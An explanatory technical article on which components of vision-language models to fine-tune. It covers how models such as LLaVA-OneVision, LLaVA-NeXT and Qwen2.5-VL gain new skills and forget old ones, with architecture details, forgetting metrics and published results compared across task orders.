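# Which parts of a vision-language model to fine-tune: new skills gained and old abilities lost

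## The parts of a vision-language model and how forgetting is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and generates text. It can caption a photograph, read a value off a chart or answer a question about a pathology slide. Researchers also call VLMs "large multimodal models" or "multimodal large language models". Most open VLMs connect a vision encoder to a language model, each trained separately beforehand, through a much smaller network called the projector.

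When a finished VLM does a task badly, such as telling the time from a clock face, the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of that task. Fine-tuning improves the new skill but often lowers scores on older ones. The size of the drop depends heavily on which of the model's weights (also called parameters) the training changes. Nearly all the measurements come from open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

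In *LLaVA-OneVision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a typical model of this size from the SigLIP vision encoder, a two-layer projector and the Qwen2 language model. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) later tuned its parts one at a time and wrote out its computations in full.

### One image, one question

The image encoder, SigLIP, turns a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 729 vectors in a 27-by-27 grid. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) records encoder output with 1,152 numbers per vector. For a larger photograph, the software divides the image into $a \times b$ crops, adds a shrunken copy of the whole, and encodes each piece separately. With $T$ vectors per piece, the total is $(ab+1)T$, so a two-by-two division gives 5 × 729 = 3,645 vectors. If the total exceeds a set limit, interpolation reduces the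 number of vectors per piece.

The language model works with vectors of 3,584 numbers. The encoder's vectors are shorter, so the projector maps each one to that length. Newer models keep this chain but change the parts. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, uses a different encoder and the later Qwen3 language model. Its projector first merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector, which cuts the number of image vectors to a quarter.

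Meanwhile, a tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The model joins the image and text vectors into one sequence, $r^{(0)}$, and the language model then handles both kinds in the same way.

Qwen2 at this size has 28 layers of identical design. Each layer contains a self-attention block and a feed-forward block, the MLP block, and each block adds its result to a running vector at every position in the sequence. For layer $l$:

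$$m^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}, \quad \text{where } a^{(l)} = \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)}))$$

$$r^{(l)} = m^{(l)} + f^{(l)}, \quad \text{where } f^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(m^{(l)}))$$

Here $m^{(l)}$ is the running vector between the two blocks, and LN is a normalization step that rescales its input. MHA stands for multi-head attention, several copies of the following operation side by side:

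$$Q = xW_Q, \quad K = xW_K, \quad V = xW_V, \quad \mathrm{MHA}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V\, W_O$$

Every position produces a query, a key and a value. The product $QK^\top$ measures how well each query matches each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps those products from growing too large. The softmax function converts them into positive weights that sum to one. Each position then adds up the values using these weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the running vector. The position that must produce the answer can therefore use information from the image vectors that cover the boots. The formula leaves out a mask that stops any position from using information from later ones. The four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the attention projections.

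The MLP block works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector from 3,584 numbers to 18,944. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so the gate's output scales each entry of the up matrix's output. The down matrix then compresses the result to 3,584 numbers. Gate-and-up tuning, which comes up often in this literature, updates the first two matrices and freezes the down matrix.

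Because every block adds to the same running vector, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\right)$$

A change to any one matrix therefore affects the output both through that block's own term in the sum and through the input to all later blocks. A last matrix $U$ converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each of 152,128 tokens, $z = U^\top r^{(L)}$, and a softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. (The formula omits a step, since models of this kind normalize the sum once more before applying $U$.) If the model answers correctly, "2" gets the highest probability. The model appends it to the sequence and runs again, repeating this until it generates an end token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the question and the answer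 so far.

### Where the parameters are

Zhu and colleagues counted the parameters of LLaVA-OneVision 7B by component. The shares follow from their counts.

| Component | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | about 400 million | 5% |
| Projector | about 20 million | 0.2% |
| Attention projections, 28 layers | 822 million | 10% |
| MLP blocks, 28 layers | 5,703 million | 71% |
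| Token embeddings (input) | 545 million | 7% |
| Output matrix $U$ | 545 million | 7% |

The model has about 8.03 billion weights in total, despite the "7B" in its name. Each MLP matrix holds 3,584 × 18,944 = 67.9 million weights, and there are three per layer. The attention projections are much smaller, at 29.4 million weights per layer, partly because the keys and values in this model are only 512 numbers wide. So when an experiment tunes the language model with its embeddings and output matrix frozen, about 87% of the weights it changes are in MLP blocks. Tuning only the gate and up matrices still changes 3.8 billion weights, more than four times as many as tuning the attention projections.

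### Fine-tuning, forgetting, LoRA and KL divergence

Fine-tuning shows the model an image, a question and the correct answer, and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. It then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, a survey of the field, write the step as

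$$W \leftarrow W - \mathcal{M} \odot \eta g$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The mask $\mathcal{M}$ contains a one for every weight that may move and a zero for every frozen one. Tuning only the projector, say, amounts to a mask with ones in the projector and zeros everywhere else.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Zhu and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the language model of LLaVA-OneVision and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for its encoder and projector, so their comparison of the visual and language sides changes both the learning rate and the component trained.

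Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new data severely damages a model's earlier knowledge and skills. Psychologists and computer scientists described it in small neural networks around 1990. Huang and colleagues define a tuned model as having forgotten if it scores worse than the original on data from the original's training distribution. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) counts any change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This wider definition includes changes that benchmarks don't measure, such as a new habit of phrasing, so a model can "forget" while its scores stay the same. Most work on VLMs uses scores to measure forgetting.

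Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix frozen and trains a small correction to it. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

with $\alpha$ a fixed scaling factor. The number of trained values falls from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$. At rank $r = 128$, one gate matrix of the Qwen2 model needs 2.9 million trained values instead of 67.9 million. After training, engineers can add the product to $W_0$ and discard the two thin matrices.

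Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. Suppose a model opens a caption with "A" nine times in ten and with "2" one time in ten, and training on a counting task makes the two equally likely. With the original model as $p$ and the tuned model as $q$, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters. This is also a small example of output shift, a change in next-token probabilities on inputs unrelated to the new task. In one variant of their training, Zhu and colleagues add a KL term to the loss to penalize moving away from the model's earlier predictions.

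### Four numbers for a sequence of tasks

In sequential fine-tuning, a model learns one task after another without going back to earlier data. Zhu and colleagues summarize such a run with four numbers. $A_{j,k}$ is the score on task $k$ after training stage $j$, where stage 0 is the original model and $K$ is the number of tasks. $H_j$ is the average score after stage $j$ on benchmarks held out of training. Zhu and colleagues use eight public benchmarks, which cover areas including diagrams, charts, scanned documents, science questions and everyday scenes.

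$$\text{Target learning} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (A_{k,k} - A_{0,k})$$

$$\text{Target forgetting} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (A_{K,k} - A_{k,k})$$

$$\text{Target overall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (A_{K,k} - A_{0,k})$$

$$\text{Held-out forgetting} = H_K - H_0$$

Target learning is the gain on each task, measured right after the model trains on it. Target forgetting is the change in performance on earlier tasks after the model trains on later ones. Target overall is the change from the original model to the end of the run across all the trained tasks, and held-out forgetting is the same change on the held-out tasks. A negative value for either forgetting metric means performance has dropped. Zhu and colleagues define the metrics in words, and dividing target forgetting by $K-1$ is the interpretation that fits their published averages.

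Here is an invented run with two tasks, counting first and clock reading second:

| Score (%) | Original model | After counting | After clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50 | 70 | 64 |
| Clock reading | 10 | 8 | 50 |
| Held-out average | 70 | 60 | 66 |

Counting gained 20 points when it was the current task. Clock reading gained 40, measured from the original model's score of 10, not the score of 8 just before training. Target learning is therefore (20 + 40)/2 = +30. Target forgetting is 64 − 70 = −6, based only on counting because it was the only earlier task. At the end, counting is 14 points above the original model's score and clock reading is 40 above, so target overall is (14 + 40)/2 = +27. Held-out forgetting is 66 − 70 = −4.

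The first three numbers depend on one another. Target overall equals target learning plus $(K-1)/K$ times target forgetting, here 30 − 3 = 27. Held-out forgetting does not depend on them. It measures only the net change, so the −4 does not show that the held-out average fell by ten points after the first task and recovered six during the second.

*CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight vision-language tasks learned in sequence, reports "backward transfer". This measure sums the same differences as target forgetting but divides by the total number of tasks, including the last, which the model has had no time to forget. In CoIN's run with LLaVA, an early open VLM, backward transfer is −32.6. Dividing by seven instead of eight would make it −37.3, so the two measures need converting to the same divisor before comparison.

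### What a lower score can mean

All of these numbers come from a scoring program that compares the model's answer with a reference, and many such programs are strict about format. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the bird task lists 32 species and accepts only the letter of the right one. The counting task requires an integer alone, and the clock task requires hours and minutes. A model that has learned to answer in words can identify the bird correctly and still score zero.

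A drop in score can therefore mean that the model has lost the knowledge, gives the right content in the wrong format, or ignores the instruction and does something else.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an answer's format affects its score. The reference answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive." The answer is correct, but exact match gives it zero. The F1 score, a softer measure, counts shared words after dropping articles and punctuation. The answer contains the whole reference (recall 1), but only one of its four remaining words is in the reference (precision 0.25), so the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.4.

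Researchers can estimate how much of a loss comes from format by grading the same answers twice. After their eight-task runs, Chen and colleagues first matched answers against the reference text, so "Two apples" failed if the reference was "Two", and then had a language model grade the content alone. LLaVA's backward transfer was −32.62 by text match and −10.88 by content. For Qwen-VL, another open VLM, the figures were −16.94 and −3.25. They concluded that the models had mainly stopped following instructions and had kept most of their knowledge. That seems right for the average, but the grader gives partial credit, so the difference between the two figures doesn't cleanly measure format errors. The loss of content was also very uneven. LLaVA's content grade for classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 97 to 55, which accounts for nearly half of its net content loss over the eight tasks.

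Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEFE* that a grader of this sort has no content to grade when a model answers in the wrong format. For example, after training on a task that calls for bounding boxes (the coordinates of a rectangle around an object), a model may answer a multiple-choice question with a bounding box. They call such failures "superficial forgetting" and reserve "essential forgetting" for answers in the right format with the wrong content. To reduce superficial forgetting, they rewrote a fifth of each task's training examples into four other answer styles. With LoRA on the CoIN tasks, this raised backward transfer from −28.62 to −20.26.

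About 70% of the loss remained after the rewriting, whereas only a third of LLaVA's loss remained under the content grader. The rewriting probably understates how much of the loss is due to format, because a modest number of varied examples may not fix every format error, while the grader probably overstates it, because a lenient grader may accept wrong answers. Format explains a good part of the losses on this benchmark, but the exact share is uncertain.

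Sometimes the answer format explains all of an apparent loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies text-only models fine-tuned for Greek, reports a 3.0-point deficit on commonsense questions across all twelve fine-tuned versions. Constraining the answer format for the same questions turned the deficit into a 1.7-point gain.

Ignored instructions overlap with format errors, since "answer with a letter" is itself an instruction. The failure is clearer when the model carries out a different task. Zhu and colleagues asked one of the models they had trained on counting to describe a picture of knitted boots, and it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." The sentence is true of the picture, but it gives a count instead of the description the user wanted.

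Shiono and colleagues used a test that distinguishes failure to follow instructions from missing knowledge. They asked models to sort short texts, such as film reviews, into two classes and varied the labels. The correct label for a positive review was sometimes "positive", sometimes a meaningless "foo", and sometimes "negative". The task requires the same knowledge each time, so a model that does well with natural labels but badly with swapped ones can tell a good review from a bad one and isn't following the labeling rule. With Llama 2-Chat 7B as the language model, F1 fell on all three label sets for every fine-tuned version except one, which had trained on text-only examples that specified the output format. Wordier answers could partly explain the drop, because F1 penalizes extra words, so the gap between natural and swapped labels within one model is better evidence of failure to follow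 instructions.

Scores can fall even on multiple-choice tests. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares language models with the VLMs built from them. Scores on knowledge and reading comprehension held up comparatively well, while scores on instruction following declined. The paper also examined whether the knowledge scores held up only because those tests were multiple choice, and found that scores on one multiple-choice test with written-out reasoning still dropped by 7.1 to 9.8 points in three of the model pairs. Several kinds of loss can also occur together. *CapTrack* (2026), which scores text-only models separately on competence, behavior and execution, found that instruction tuning on legal text lowered Llama models' scores by 4.3% on knowledge tests and by 14.1% on how fully their answers covered the question.

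Even when a model answers the right question in the right format but gets the content wrong, this does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) treats performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", roughly the model's readiness to apply that knowledge to the task, and attributes many sudden drops to lost task alignment. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested the idea with invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts a small text-only model held. While the model trained only on new people, its recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although none of those facts appeared again. The facts that came back must have survived the collapse, so the number of correctly formatted wrong answers is only an upper limit on how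 much knowledge fine-tuning has erased.

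## Tuning the components of LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL

Zhu and colleagues ran their sequential fine-tuning on LLaVA-OneVision and on two other open models. LLaVA-NeXT, from 2024, contains Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba released in 2025, contains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers trained each model on five tasks in turn: naming bird species, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in photographs and reading clocks.

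The published figures for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL come from the default task order alone, while those for LLaVA-OneVision are averages over three task orders. The vision encoder and projector were also trained together on these two models, as a single "vision side", rather than in separate runs as on LLaVA-OneVision.

The training settings differed too. Qwen2.5-VL was trained with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for every part and a batch size of 64. LLaVA-NeXT was trained with LLaVA-OneVision's lower rates ($5 \times 10^{-6}$, or $2 \times 10^{-6}$ on the vision side) and its batch size of 32. Every run made one pass through the data, so Qwen2.5-VL took about half as many steps. Its learning rate was four times as high on the language side and ten times as high on the vision side. Differences between the two models' results could therefore come from the training settings as well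 as from the models themselves.

Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-NeXT averaged 31.5% on the five target tasks and 59.9% on the eight held-out benchmarks. The changes below are in percentage points.

| LLaVA-NeXT: weights updated | Target learning | Target forgetting | Target overall | Held-out forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +31.7 | −20.3 | +15.4 | −32.0 |
| Vision encoder and projector | +0.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −13.4 |
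| Whole language model | +36.2 | −21.2 | +19.3 | −35.9 |
| Attention projections | +28.3 | −7.9 | +21.9 | −7.7 |
| MLP blocks | +34.9 | −10.3 | +26.6 | −16.3 |
| Gate and up matrices | +28.0 | −8.9 | +20.9 | −8.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL started much higher, at 52.1% on the target tasks and 77.9% on the held-out benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-VL: weights updated | Target learning | Target forgetting | Target overall | Held-out forgetting |
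|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +17.3 | −5.2 | +13.1 | −17.5 |
| Vision encoder and projector | +12.1 | −9.1 | +4.9 | −6.2 |
| Whole language model | +16.8 | −5.9 | +12.1 | −24.6 |
| Attention projections | +16.1 | −1.6 | +14.9 | +0.6 |
| MLP blocks | +17.7 | −4.8 | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Gate and up matrices | +16.8 | +0.4 | +17.1 | −4.6 |

### Attention and gate-and-up tuning forget least

On both models, every recipe that updates language-model weights produces larger gains on the target tasks than tuning the vision side does. Among those recipes, attention tuning and gate-and-up tuning reduce held-out benchmark scores the least. On LLaVA-NeXT, training only the attention projections instead of the whole language model makes the target gain 7.9 points smaller and the drop in held-out scores 28.2 points smaller. On Qwen2.5-VL, the differences are 0.7 and 25.2 points.

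The ranking is more consistent across models than the size of the losses. With attention tuning, LLaVA-OneVision lost only 0.6 points on average over its three orders, but LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7 points, so it is too strong to say as a general rule that attention tuning causes no forgetting.

The difference is larger when the three models are compared in the same task order. In the default order, training the whole language model lowered LLaVA-OneVision's held-out score by 9.5 points, and training only the MLP blocks lowered it by 3.6. Attention tuning raised it by 0.1, and gate-and-up tuning lowered it by 0.2. The default order was also mild for LLaVA-OneVision, whose average losses across three orders were 23.3 points when training the whole language model and 15.7 when training only the MLP blocks. If order matters as much on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, their results from a single order could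 also be far from their averages.

Most of the change in the held-out averages comes from a few benchmarks. On LLaVA-NeXT, charts and scanned documents account for about 70% of the net loss under both attention tuning and gate-and-up tuning. Attention tuning lowered the chart score from 69.2 to 49.4 and the document score from 72.7 to 48.9, while the scores on two broad multiple-choice benchmarks, MMStar and SeedBench, hardly changed.

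Qwen2.5-VL's average gain of 0.6 points across the eight benchmarks with attention tuning comes entirely from ScienceQA (multiple-choice school science questions), where its score rose from 76.7 to 85.9. The other seven benchmarks fell by 0.6 points on average, the same as LLaVA-OneVision's loss. The full ScienceQA gain was already present after the first stage, when the model had trained only on bird pictures with lettered answers. The model had probably become better at answering with just a letter, since bird pictures teach no science. With gate-and-up tuning, the ScienceQA score was 65.3 at the end of the sequence, and ScienceQA accounts for half of the gap between the two recipes on this model.

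### Results that differ between the models

On LLaVA-NeXT, tuning the full MLP blocks gave the largest overall gain on the target tasks, +26.6 against +20.9 for gate-and-up tuning. On LLaVA-OneVision, gate-and-up tuning gained more, +27.1 against +15.5 for full MLP tuning. Nearly all of the full-MLP advantage on LLaVA-NeXT comes from clock reading, one of the five tasks, where the full-MLP model reached 54.2% and the gate-and-up model 27.6%. Clock reading was the last task in the sequence, so no later training could erode that gain. The result suggests that freezing the down matrix, as gate-and-up tuning does, can limit learning on a hard new task, but full MLP tuning might not have had the largest overall gain if clock reading had come at the start.

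The vision side differs more. Tuning it brought 12.1 points of target learning on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.1 on LLaVA-NeXT, and both averages hide very uneven results:

| Gain on each task from tuning the vision side | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −28.4 | +10.9 |
| Counting | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Pathology | +20.9 | +0.1 |
| Text in photographs | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Clocks | +4.4 | +49.3 |

LLaVA-NeXT's bird accuracy fell from 32.6% to 4.2% immediately after training on birds, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 32 options. In the same stage, the held-out average dropped from 59.8 to 8.2 and the chart score fell to 0.1. The +0.1 is therefore the average of one failed stage and some moderate gains, and is not evidence that the vision side of this model cannot learn. The failure happened at the lowest learning rate in the study.

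Qwen2.5-VL's vision side learned clocks very well and birds fairly well. During the counting stage, bird accuracy fell from 92.3% to 81.4%, exactly the original score. After the counting, pathology and text stages, all thirteen scores (five target tasks and eight held-out benchmarks) were within 1.3 points of the original model's. It's odd that three rounds of training left the scores so close to the original when the bird stage had clearly changed the model. Further training could conceivably have undone the bird updates, but accidentally reloading the original weights would produce similar results, and we can't tell from the published scores which happened. All of the net loss on the held-out benchmarks came in the final clock stage, which also lowered counting accuracy from 58.2% to 33.1%.

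Other experiments support the view that training Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder can improve the model. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) trains models on controlled edits to images. Tuning only the encoder of the 7B model raised its average benchmark score by 1.31 points and its score on a counting test by 5 points. Training the language model as well added another 1.34 points to the average.

*DB-3DME* (2026) adds a small network to the same model to output a numerical rating for a 3D mesh. Adapting the language model as well as the vision encoder and this network improved none of the metrics, possibly because the task requires no written answer. Answer format matters much more in Zhu and colleagues' tasks.

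### The Qwen2.5-VL counting stage taught no counting

The original Qwen2.5-VL answered 58.6% of the counting questions correctly. After the counting stage, which trained on 36,140 counting examples, every recipe that updated the language model scored lower than that.

| Qwen2.5-VL: weights updated | Counting, before the stage | Counting, after it | Held-out average, before | Held-out average, after |
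|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 55.6 | 50.6 | 70.0 | 15.3 |
| Whole language model | 55.8 | 47.0 | 59.5 | 13.1 |
| MLP blocks | 56.6 | 50.0 | 74.3 | 7.4 |
| Gate and up matrices | 59.7 | 49.6 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| Attention projections | 59.9 | 53.4 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 56.4 | 59.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 |

The counting test has 535 pictures, so a single score has a sampling error of about two points. The 5.2-point drop from the original model after attention tuning could therefore be partly noise, but the 11.6-point drop after tuning the whole language model is too large for noise to explain.

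The training set doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL's failure, because the same examples improved counting in the other models. At this stage of the default order, tuning the language model raised LLaVA-OneVision's counting accuracy from 52.4% to 70.2%, and the language-side recipes raised LLaVA-NeXT's from 45.7% to between 57.5% and 63.3%. Qwen2.5-VL's higher starting score doesn't explain the failure either, because LLaVA-OneVision ended well above that score. The higher learning rate is an obvious possible cause, but no run in this comparison varied it separately.

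Much of the held-out collapse seems to have been a failure to give answers in the required form. After the counting stage, the model with a fully tuned language model scored 0.0 on four multiple-choice benchmarks and on birds. Random letters would have scored higher on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the model must have mostly stopped answering with letters. Its score on charts, where many answers are numbers, rose from 41.9 to 49.1 during the stage. But a preference for numbers can't fully explain the collapse, because with MLP tuning the chart score fell to 0.0 while the SeedBench score, originally 74.1, was still 20.5. Later stages reversed much of the collapse, so the held-out losses were much smaller at the end of the sequence.

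The failed counting stage also lowers the target-learning figures for Qwen2.5-VL. Excluding counting, the five recipes that update language-model weights gain between 21.5 and 24.4 points per task, compared with 16.1 to 17.7 when it is included. Text reading added almost nothing to these gains, since the model already scored 83.0% and finished that stage between 81.5% and 83.8%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the model's smaller gains to its stronger starting scores, which fits the text-reading result, but in counting the problem was the training itself.

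### Component comparisons on newer models

Newer models still forget when fine-tuned. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tuned all the weights of Qwen3-VL-2B on a sequence of five tasks. The model's score on MedBook, one of those tasks, fell from 48.73% before the sequence to 35.65% after it. Studies that split newer models into components mostly use different tasks and divide the weights differently from Zhu and colleagues, so none directly replicates their experiment.

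The most detailed comparison concerns the projector. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, taught Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to describe 3D point clouds, which are sets of colored points sampled from an object's surface. They attached a frozen point-cloud encoder to each model through a new projector. In one set of runs they trained only the projector, and in the other they also trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers of the language model. Every run had 16 hours on one GPU.

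Projector-only training generally matched or beat joint training on 3D classification at equal training time, partly because it was about twice as fast and so processed more examples. With the same number of examples, projector-only training did better on one benchmark and joint training did better on the other.

Joint training changed the existing abilities of the two Qwen models as follows:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, original | After joint training | Qwen3.5-9B, original | After joint training |
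|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 69.13 | 70.53 | 74.57 | 74.27 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.41 | 38.82 | 83.55 | 67.84 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.90 | 81.96 | 92.34 | 92.34 |
| Questions about driving scenes (LingoQA) | 70.40 | 58.80 | 75.00 | 68.40 |
| Pointing to places in an image (RefSpatialBench) | 20.94 | 1.81 | 38.27 | 27.80 |

The tuned models kept their knowledge but became much worse at following instructions, especially the smaller model. Some vision scores rose, but Iskandar and colleagues consider those gains misleading because the scoring program only compared the probabilities of the listed options and didn't require a usable written answer. On open questions, the tuned models sometimes gave a caption instead of the requested number. The counting-trained models described earlier made the opposite mistake, giving a count when the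 user wanted a caption.

The projector-only runs caused no forgetting, which the design guarantees because ordinary images and text never pass through the new projector and all the older weights stay frozen. Tuning a projector that the model already uses for photographs can cause forgetting, and it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's held-out score by 1.3 points. The new projector also started with no training on the 3D input, which may explain why training it helped much more than tuning LLaVA-OneVision's projector, which added 2.3 points on the target tasks.

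Newer results disagree about how much training the vision encoder helps. *A Reverse Sign Language Dictionary* (2026) fine-tuned InternVL3-8B to recognize signs from video. Adding LoRA to the vision encoder as well as the language model and projector raised retrieval accuracy by 4.5 points, but with 200 test items the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). The report on *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a model that turns text and images into vectors for search, found large gains on multimodal tasks from training the Gemma 4 vision encoder. It also describes the earlier evidence on freezing encoders in text-generating models as mixed.

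Restricting the update does not always preserve much of a model's existing ability. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which generated images people prefer. Training only the last four layers, or using LoRA at rank 2 or 8, preserved slightly more visual understanding than full fine-tuning but gave lower accuracy on the preference task. These methods limit the depth or rank of the update without separating attention from MLP weights, so they don't test the split that mattered most in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

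Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, comes closer to that split, but with text-only models. He taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts over 40 passes through the data, at a learning rate chosen to put old abilities under stress. He measured those abilities by the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. That score was 57.7% before training. It fell to 26.3% after full fine-tuning, and to 35.6% when he froze all the attention weights and trained the rest, mostly MLP blocks. Both versions learned about 99% of the facts. Freezing attention prevented only about 30% of the loss. This is in line with the full-MLP runs on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, where the models forgot less than when the whole language model was tuned, but still forgot a lot.

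## Task order and losses that later reverse

Zhu and colleagues tested every model after each training stage, so their scores show when a loss occurred and whether it lasted. These are the held-out averages for LLaVA-OneVision in the default order, starting from 76.4 in every run:

| LLaVA-OneVision: weights updated | Birds | Counting | Pathology | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
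| Vision encoder | 75.6 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Projector | 76.4 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Whole language model | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| MLP blocks | 76.7 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| Gate and up matrices | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| Attention projections | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.5 |

With full tuning, training on birds did not lower the average score on old tasks. Training on counting then lowered it by 13.8 points, training on pathology questions recovered 11.2 of those points, and training on clock reading lowered it by another 8.6. Tuning the language model or only its MLP blocks produced the same pattern with smaller changes. Attention tuning kept the average within half a point of its starting value throughout.

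The fully tuned model's score on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about science diagrams, rose from 57.9 to 80.4 during training on the pathology data, which contain no such diagrams. Recovery here means that a held-out score rises after training on something else.

### The final score depends on where the sequence stops

Full tuning has lost 10.9 points by the end of the default task order, but its average loss over three orders, including that one, is 27.4 points. This implies an average loss of about 35.7 points for the other two orders. The same calculation gives average losses for the other two orders of 30.2 points when tuning the whole language model, 21.8 for the MLP blocks, about 3 for gate-and-up tuning and about 1 for attention tuning.

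One of the other two orders is pathology, birds, text, clocks, counting. The second is clocks, text, pathology, counting, birds. Zhu and colleagues publish curves for both but not the underlying scores. In the order that ends on birds, the recipes that lost a lot during the counting stage rebounded during the bird stage, and earlier losses from training on clock reading also reversed. The order that ends on counting has no later stage for recovery, so it probably accounts for most of the two orders' combined loss of 71.3 points. If the order ending on birds lost 10.9 points, like the default order, the one ending on counting would have lost about 60, leaving a held-out average near 16.

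Training on counting does much less damage when it is the only task. When each run starts from the original model, full tuning on counting loses 9.0 points and full tuning on clocks loses 5.4. The net loss over all five separate runs totals 15.9 points, less than half of 35.7, so the damage from a task must depend on the training that came before it.

The stopping point matters on the other two models as well. LLaVA-NeXT starts from a held-out average of 59.8 and Qwen2.5-VL from 77.9.

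| Model and weights updated | Birds | Counting | Pathology | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT: whole model | 48.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: vision encoder and projector | 8.2 | 2.3 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: whole language model | 50.2 | 31.2 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: MLP blocks | 55.4 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: gate and up matrices | 57.4 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 51.1 |
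| LLaVA-NeXT: attention projections | 57.0 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: whole model | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: vision encoder and projector | 77.6 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: whole language model | 59.5 | 13.1 | 45.1 | 67.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: MLP blocks | 74.3 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: gate and up matrices | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
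| Qwen2.5-VL: attention projections | 77.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 78.5 |

Most of the final loss on LLaVA-NeXT comes from the clock stage. When the whole language model was tuned, the held-out average was down 6.5 points before this stage and 35.9 points after it. If the sequence had stopped one task earlier, the six recipes would have lost between 1.2 and 7.1 points.

On Qwen2.5-VL, stopping earlier would change the ranking. Full MLP tuning is 2.3 points ahead of gate-and-up tuning after the text stage and 6.4 points behind it after the clock stage. Attention tuning has the highest held-out average on both models after both stages.

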